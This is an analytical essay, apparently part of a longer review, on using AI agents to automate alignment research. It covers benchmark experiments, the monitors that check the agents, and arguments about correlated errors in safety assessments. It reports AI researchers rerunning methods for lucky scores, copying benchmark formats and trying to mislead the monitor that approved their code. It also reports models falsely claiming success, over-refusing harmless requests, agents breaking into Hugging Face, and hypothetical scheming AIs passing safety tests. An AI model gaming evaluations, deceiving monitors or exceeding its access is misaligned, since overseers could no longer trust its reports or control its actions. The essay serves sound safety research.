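Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AARs a broader job with more safeguards. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already had ways to measure. These included deception (stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). For each failure, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model by training it further.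 The work went in a loop:

1. Before the loop began, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, detailed enough for an AAR to reproduce them.
2. An AAR read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper without results. The system froze the text, so the AAR could not adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
3. One AI monitor checked that the training code followed the rules, and another checked that it matched the paper.
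4. The AAR trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model. The AAR posted the result and the code to a shared forum, then started again, for up to 48 hours in all.

The rules prohibited training on benchmark data or on text from the AAR or any larger model, so an AAR could not simply have the small model imitate Claude. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own answers.

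Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the AARs tried to improve. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The AARs' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

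The winning method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, stated facts correctly when asked neutrally but often contradicted them if the user offered a tip for a pleasing answer or planted a false statement in the text. The AAR trained the model to give the same answer under this pressure as it gave when asked neutrally. It also used pairs of prompts, identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

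### Results on hidden tests and larger models

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. This is the strongest result in the experiment, because the AARs never saw the benchmark and so could not adapt their methods to its questions. But beating the original model is a modest standard, especially since the researchers had chosen models with plenty of room to improve.

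For each failure, the researchers then picked whichever leading method had the best held-out score and applied it to a larger model. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The original models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small compared with the models that leading companies sell.

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario, talks to the model and has an AI judge rate the model's worst behavior. The AARs' methods did better than the original models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. But methods with higher benchmark scores did not always get better audit scores. For deception, the original model's audit score was 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the benchmark ranking lowered it to 5.4, while the winning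 method lowered it only to 5.7. The pattern was similar for the only other failure examined this way. The last part of the AARs' search may have improved the benchmark scores more than the models' behavior, although eight methods are too few to be sure.

Alongside the improvements, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The experiment rejected methods that it found to damage general ability, but this check could rule out only a large decline, because it used so few questions that it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points.

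In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples. But it optimized that audit score directly, so the comparison is weak evidence about alignment beyond the ten failures.

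### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The AARs' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

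The researchers don't call this a direct comparison, because the AARs constantly saw how their ideas performed and tried again, while the people could not. This mattered because a method scored zero if it damaged general ability too much, and a person who saw that result might have fixed it with gentler training. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

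For each failure, the AARs' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, while people submitted about four ideas. Every score includes some random error, so choosing the highest favors lucky methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. Scoring the best human and AAR methods on the held-out benchmark would have removed most of this advantage.

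The result is evidence that AARs can search through many methods cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both relied on training the model to stick to its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

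Five AARs that each started from a different human idea for jailbreaks converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts, and did no better than AARs without guidance. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, different starting points helped a great deal. AARs without human ideas also converged. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Who checks the work

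People designed the checks, but they did not repeat them for each of the 1,601 methods. The table lists who or what did.

| Check | Done by | Depends on AI judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and inspecting benchmarks | People | No |
| Keeping held-out data from the AARs | File permissions | No |
| Fixing the write-up before the results | Software | No |
| Testing general ability | Answer keys and fixed rules | No |
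| Scoring safety benchmarks, including held-out ones | Fixed rules or LLM judges, depending on the benchmark | Partly |
| Approving the training code | Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AARs | Yes |
| Comparing the code with the write-up | A second AI monitor | Yes |
| Auditing behavior with Petri | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Looking for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes |

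A shared blind spot could most easily affect the monitor's approval of the code, because the same model wrote it. For example, the rules prohibit training data that imitates a benchmark, but it takes judgement to decide whether an invented example imitates a benchmark or just addresses the same failure. If Opus 4.8 misjudges this as a researcher, it will probably make the same mistake as a monitor. A monitor from another company might help, but only partly, since different companies' models also share many errors.

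Petri has a similar weakness. Claude both writes the scenarios and rates the behavior, so the audit can miss problems that Claude's scenarios do not provoke or that Claude does not detect. The ban on training with Claude's text gives some protection, because the small models could not learn Claude's habits directly from its answers.

The safeguards that don't depend on AI judgement are harder to fool in this way. File permissions keep the held-out data hidden even if every Claude model would consider it harmless to look. An answer key marks a wrong sum as wrong no matter who devised the training method, much as Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof step. But an answer key can't show whether a benchmark measures what people care about, so in the experiment people read about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark.

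The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, and drops "Reliably" from the title. Both changes are improvements, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and LLMs, which are also fallible, scored some of them.

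The frozen write-ups make the methods easier for people to inspect. According to Anthropic's article on the earlier experiment, any use of automated researchers will need such inspection. But with 1,601 methods, people will probably read mainly the winners, and they rely on the automated scores to identify those.

### Detected cheating

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the full record of every attempt, called a trajectory, for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. The two models found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an AAR had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other AARs copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and the researchers did not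 report it as a winning method.

The 2.4% includes only detected cheating. If the search caught half of all cheating, the true rate would be about 5%, and if it caught a tenth, about 24%. The researchers could estimate what share of cheating the search catches by planting known examples in the records, as the *BMJ* trial did with errors in papers, but they report no such test.

The search may miss cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate hacks, and reports that current agents don't locate them well enough. The AARs were also not trying hard to hide what they were doing. In the examples that Chen and colleagues quote, an AAR explained it openly in its reasoning. An AAR more determined to score well might not write its plans down.

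### Failures without a benchmark

Success on the ten chosen failures is weak evidence about failures that have no benchmark. An improvement on one test may not carry over even to another test of the same failure. Chen and colleagues had one team of AARs work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, using a single benchmark instead of three. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two benchmarks it had not been optimized for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

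Using several benchmarks produced methods that transferred better to held-out benchmarks, but the researchers deliberately chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism. The deception benchmarks, for example, test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Lying because a user told it to is a different mechanism, and a fix for one may not fix the other. Success on all ten held-out benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the methods would work on other kinds of deception, and even weaker evidence that they would work on failures outside the ten.

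Optimizing one measure can also make something else worse. When AARs worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, some of the highest-scoring models refused even harmless requests, and one complied with only 6% of them. The researchers had foreseen this and rejected such models automatically, but they could not have screened for a side effect they hadn't thought of.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* that standard alignment tests do not measure most of the behaviors that led to the incident, and that safety researchers had not singled them out as especially concerning. Some of the behaviors became egregious only in combination.

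Slocum and colleagues reproduced the behaviors with publicly available models, but say they succeeded only because they knew what to look for. An AI auditor could also produce similar behaviors when they described each one to it. AI can therefore help build a test for a failure, which an AAR could then try to improve, but someone has to notice and describe the failure first. *Aligning Autoresearch* similarly finds that people remain pivotal in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas.

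Broader audits don't remove this dependence. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the behaviors involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an experiment in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations found no severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

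Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict an AI system's new or rare failures from how the system was built and what went wrong in earlier versions. Researchers could test the model on those earlier versions by checking whether it would have predicted the failures people later found. But that test would not reward the model for predicting a failure that nobody has found yet, or penalize it for missing one.

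## Can AI-produced evidence show that the next AI is safe?

Even a company that has fixed every failure it can test for must still decide whether its new AI system is safe to use. Someone has to estimate from all the available evidence how likely the system is to be safe, including in situations nobody has tested. This estimate is an overall safety assessment, and it may be a formal report or just one person's opinion. Some alignment researchers want each generation of AI to help produce the assessment of the next. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI involved is trying to deceive them.

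### The case for the plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Like Anthropic, he worries that safety work will fall behind if AI speeds up only the work of making AI more powerful. He supports slowing AI development but doubts that the world will slow down enough.

Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It doesn't have to be a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. He argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could build a safe superintelligence alone could also build an alignment MVP and then have much faster help.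 An alignment MVP may still be within reach even if people working alone couldn't build a safe superintelligence.

The plan also relies on people being able to judge research they could not have produced. Checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it, so a few experts might pick out the best of thousands of AI proposals. Leike, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people will be able to read and understand a human-level AI researcher's work because it will be in their own field.

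Bowkis and colleagues describe one way for AI systems to help assess their successors. People first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 then helps gather the evidence on Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on. Each agent is meant to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that nobody has to assess a system far beyond any they have seen.

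Carlsmith is more hopeful about the kinds of research that people have a good record of judging, where progress can be measured or an experiment can prove an idea wrong. Their record is much worse in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. He therefore expects AI to take over experimental alignment research first, and then to run large numbers of experiments on how people can judge the other kinds of research. But he grants that a safety assessment partly depends on thinking and arguing, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances.

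### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about this step because it depends on fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear test of success. One example is deciding what a research paper implies.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses reliably, so developers can train an AI on their answers. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI trained on people's answers will also learn their shared mistakes.

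A safety assessment involves at least two tasks that may be like this. One is deciding what a measurement implies. Developers can't safely give an AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in a test or the behavior of a weaker model they deliberately made to misbehave. They then have to judge how much they can infer from this about the real system. The other task is combining many results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

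Even tasks with clear success criteria involve judgement calls. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did. A reader replying to Leike's post made a similar point about code, where an agent makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention. People can't check all of these choices separately without redoing the work.

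Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can be systematically wrong about research, and their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. The example is weaker than it seems, because the physicists' belief was reasonable. They had good evidence that light was a wave, and the other waves they knew all needed a medium. Studies of peer review offer more direct evidence. The NeurIPS committees' disagreements could be mostly random, but the evaluators who gave higher ratings to padded reviews were making a systematic error, and an AI trained on those ratings would learn to pad its reviews.

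### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect them to be worse when AI does the work, though the evidence for some of these reasons is much better than for others.

They think AI research will be more strongly optimized for human approval than human research is. Training an AI on people's ratings removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. This is plausible, but the examples so far are of mistakes that people caught, so they can't show how much misleading work goes unnoticed. When companies gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Both models date from April 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) similarly describes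 AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks.

AI may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test under the name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but others are subtler. Language models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from small clues, so a model might realize that another AI wrote the scenario and that it is therefore probably being tested, even though a human reviewer would see nothing wrong.

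The best-supported reason is that AI systems' mistakes are more correlated. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers to questions with known answers, and a research program might use many copies of a single model. But most of the measurements come from short questions, so nobody knows how correlated the errors would be in research on whether an AI is scheming. If agents also start inventing the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every method they optimize against it.

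The volume of AI-produced research makes the other problems worse. Agents can produce more studies than people can read carefully, and each new study may share an assumption with any of the earlier ones. A company could use only as much research as its staff can check, but it would lose some of the speed it used AI to gain.

The remaining reason is a conjecture that the safety of a superintelligence may depend on arguments that use concepts people can't follow. AI has already written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is too long for anyone to read. Lean, a program that checks proofs, could check it, but no comparable program can check an argument that an AI is safe. This concern applies mainly to the later stages of the plan. The plan's supporters could agree to stop when they no longer understand the arguments, though a company with competitors might find that hard.

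### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can go wrong because a single study is wrong, for example if its code has a bug or its conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, in which every study is sound but people combine them badly. They imagine ten papers that all find a new AI safe and all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

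Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, people think there is a 50% chance that the new AI is scheming. Each paper reports one test. An AI that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming AI passes half the time, so each pass favors safety by 2 to 1. The new AI passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is scheming is now

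(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, for example that the AI can't tell when people are testing it. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, a scheming AI will pass every test. The probability that a scheming AI passes all ten is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024), or about 0.201. The chance that the new AI is scheming is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

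An assessor who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, even if they assessed each paper correctly. The table shows how the gap grows.

| Number of tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

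More papers of the same kind can't bring the risk below about 17%, just as more reviewers with the same blind spot can't catch the errors that fall in it. The string of passes also raises the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, because the AI is certain to pass if the assumption is false.

A different starting estimate would not remove the error. If people had begun with a 5% chance of scheming, ten passes would lower it to about 1% if the tests share the assumption and to 0.005% if they don't. People who wrongly believed that the tests didn't share it would still put the chance about 200 times too low.

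The table also gives some support to the worry about volume. Wrongly assuming independence cuts the estimated risk by about half with three papers, and by a factor of more than 100,000 with 20.

Giving each AI-written paper less weight doesn't solve this problem. If an assessor counted each pass as favoring safety by only 1.5 to 1, ten passes would still seem to reduce the risk to 1.7%, and 20 to 0.03%. People who distrust AI-written research might discount it anyway, since reducing overconfidence may be worth learning less from it.

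Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks priced bundles of mortgages with models that estimated how often loans would default together. The estimates were based on years when house prices were rising. When prices fell, many borrowers defaulted at the same time.

In alignment research, the shared assumption could come from the agents' common training, the human reviewers' common biases, or a method that a whole field uses. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but others may appear suddenly. If a new AI becomes able to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

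### Whether people would do better alone

People working without AI would also share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains both kinds of error. They claim only that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors than human research after people have reviewed it, and nobody has tested this directly. They identify a way the plan could fail but don't estimate how likely that is.

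Whether AI help is worth the risk also depends on what the developer would do without it. If the company would release its next system anyway, an assessment based on a lot of imperfect research by AI may be better than one a few people put together in a hurry. If the company would otherwise wait, a falsely reassuring assessment could cause a disaster by leading it to release an unsafe system.

AI-produced evidence is easier to trust when it shows that a system is dangerous. Suppose an AI doing research finds a situation in which the new system lies about its work. People can recreate the situation and read the lie, so it doesn't much matter how the AI found it. Evidence of safety consists largely of failures to find anything wrong, so it's only as good as the search. Carlsmith values automated research for the evidence of danger it could produce, even if it never shows how to build a safe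 superintelligence.

### Whether later research can correct the mistake

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because somebody eventually finds the error. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, and argue that in alignment it could fail altogether. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may discover the error only by releasing a dangerous AI. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes researchers can safely learn from. By contrast, Carlsmith says that when a mistake spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, researchers can usually try again.

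This argument is strong for scheming but too pessimistic about misbehavior that appears early. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents, but the incidents revealed it. Because the damage was limited, the company could then add tests. A scheming AI would have a reason to avoid such incidents until it was capable enough to succeed.

Small steps make the first serious failure more likely to be survivable, but they also require more assessments. If each of ten assessments leaves an independent 1% chance of releasing a scheming AI, the chance of releasing at least one is 9.6%. If people wrongly approve Agent 3, a scheming AI will help to assess Agent 4, and the assumption that no AI is trying to deceive anyone will no longer hold. Bowkis and colleagues therefore say that an assessment of an agent that will do alignment research must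 also cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

### Training on tasks that people can check

One proposed remedy is to train AI on research tasks that people can check, in the hope that it will then do well on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. It's hard to tell whether such an experiment is any good, but much easier to check whether an AI has correctly predicted how models will score on existing honesty tests. An AI trained to predict those scores might learn what makes models honest. Or it might only learn what makes them do well on the tests, including any flaws the tests have.

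Carlsmith suggests measuring how well skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success would be some evidence that training on level 2 would work for level 3. But people can't check the answers at level 3 as they can at level 2. The AI might have learned at level 1 to give correct answers, or to give answers that look correct to people, and these are the same only as long as people can tell whether an answer is correct.

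The record so far is mixed. Methods from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment carried over to some new tasks but not to others. Leike reported in January 2026 that his team had focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. If that's right, the lack of progress is better evidence about the available test tasks than about whether the approach can work.

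AI's success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence that it will do well on safety assessments. People can usually recognize good writing, so developers have had reliable feedback to train AI on.

### Debate and breaking a question into parts

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue about whether a claim is true and a person decides which is right. Ideally, the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step, so the judge has to understand only that step. Other methods break a large question into smaller ones, have people or AI answer them, and combine the answers.

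Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let a crowd of people with no training in physics evaluate new work in string theory, however small each person's part of the task. But he notes that the first goal is easier than it sounds, because experts would be judging research at about their own level rather than the work of a superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Second, breaking up the question helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

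The other obstacle is combining the answers. In its original form, debate treats a claim as a series of deductions, which is sound if every step is sound. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on each other. In the ten-paper example, a judge could check every paper, find no mistakes and still arrive at 0.1%.

A good debater would point out the assumption the papers share, which is an advantage over checking them one at a time. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. An estimate of 20% gives a 17% chance of scheming, and an estimate of 2% gives a 2% chance. The result depends almost entirely on this estimate, which the debate has not made precise.

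### Fewer studies, or more varied ones

If one experiment could prove that an AI wasn't scheming, nobody would have to combine results from different studies. Without such an experiment, an assessment can rest on a few important studies, which have fewer hidden connections between them than thousands would. An AI could choose the most important studies, but people would then have to trust its choice.

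Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a much larger body of research has found. A second AI would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. People would have much less to read and could read it more carefully. However, the score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so if the old ones share a false assumption, new studies that repeat it could score very well.

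Choosing studies that could fail for different reasons, or testing the assumption itself, would help more. The next table continues the illustration, again with a 50% starting chance of scheming and an AI that passes every test.

| Evidence | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten papers that share one assumption | 17% |
| Twenty papers that share one assumption | 17% |
| Five papers on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20% chance of being false | 5% |
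| Ten papers that share one assumption, after a separate study has cut the chance that it is false to 2% | 2% |

One good study of the assumption is more useful here than any number of additional papers that rely on it. But an automated research program could easily produce those papers instead, because they are more of the work it can already do.

Safety engineers can track such connections with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records which claims depend on which others and how strongly. Bowkis and colleagues mention that it may help. Assessors would have to write down the assumptions they know about and put numbers on them, which they might otherwise avoid, but they couldn't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

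### Working around fuzzy tasks

Leike thinks automating alignment research can achieve a lot even if AI remains poor at hard fuzzy tasks. Researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. Where they can't, they could write scoring rules and refine them whenever an AI finds a loophole. They could also train models on examples of good research judgement, or let agents try many things and keep only the most interesting findings. To become more confident in those findings, they could have agents replicate them many times.

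Replication would catch bugs and lucky results. It would be much less effective against errors that the agents share, which was the main objection in the reader's reply. The reader argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. In the illustration, repeating each of the ten tests a hundred times would leave the risk at about 17%.

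Chen and colleagues discussed the argument in August 2026 without disputing it, and cited the danger of hard-to-judge tasks as a reason to have their automated researchers work on failures for which benchmarks already exist. This sensible limit allows AI to do a lot of useful work, but it leaves open how to get from good results on those benchmarks to an overall safety assessment.

### Testing whether people catch the errors

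Researchers could find out how serious the problem is before anyone relies on such an assessment. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a 2026 post, describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and see whether they notice. If they missed simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to find subtle ones. The post's author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might.

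Bowkis and colleagues suggest several other tests. Non-experts could use AI to judge questions that experts can already answer, which would show how much methods such as debate help. Researchers could give agents the records of research projects that ended after the agents' training data did, so that only the researchers would know how each project turned out. Agents could also predict sets of related events, to test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent.

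In the test closest to the problem, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Most of the errors would probably be in single papers, as in the *BMJ* trial. To test how well people combine evidence, the first team could also build a collection in which each paper is sound on its own but all rest on the same false assumption. The second team would then have to estimate the overall risk as well as look for mistakes. If it also assessed human-written papers with the same kind of flaw, the researchers could see whether AI-written research is more likely to mislead people.
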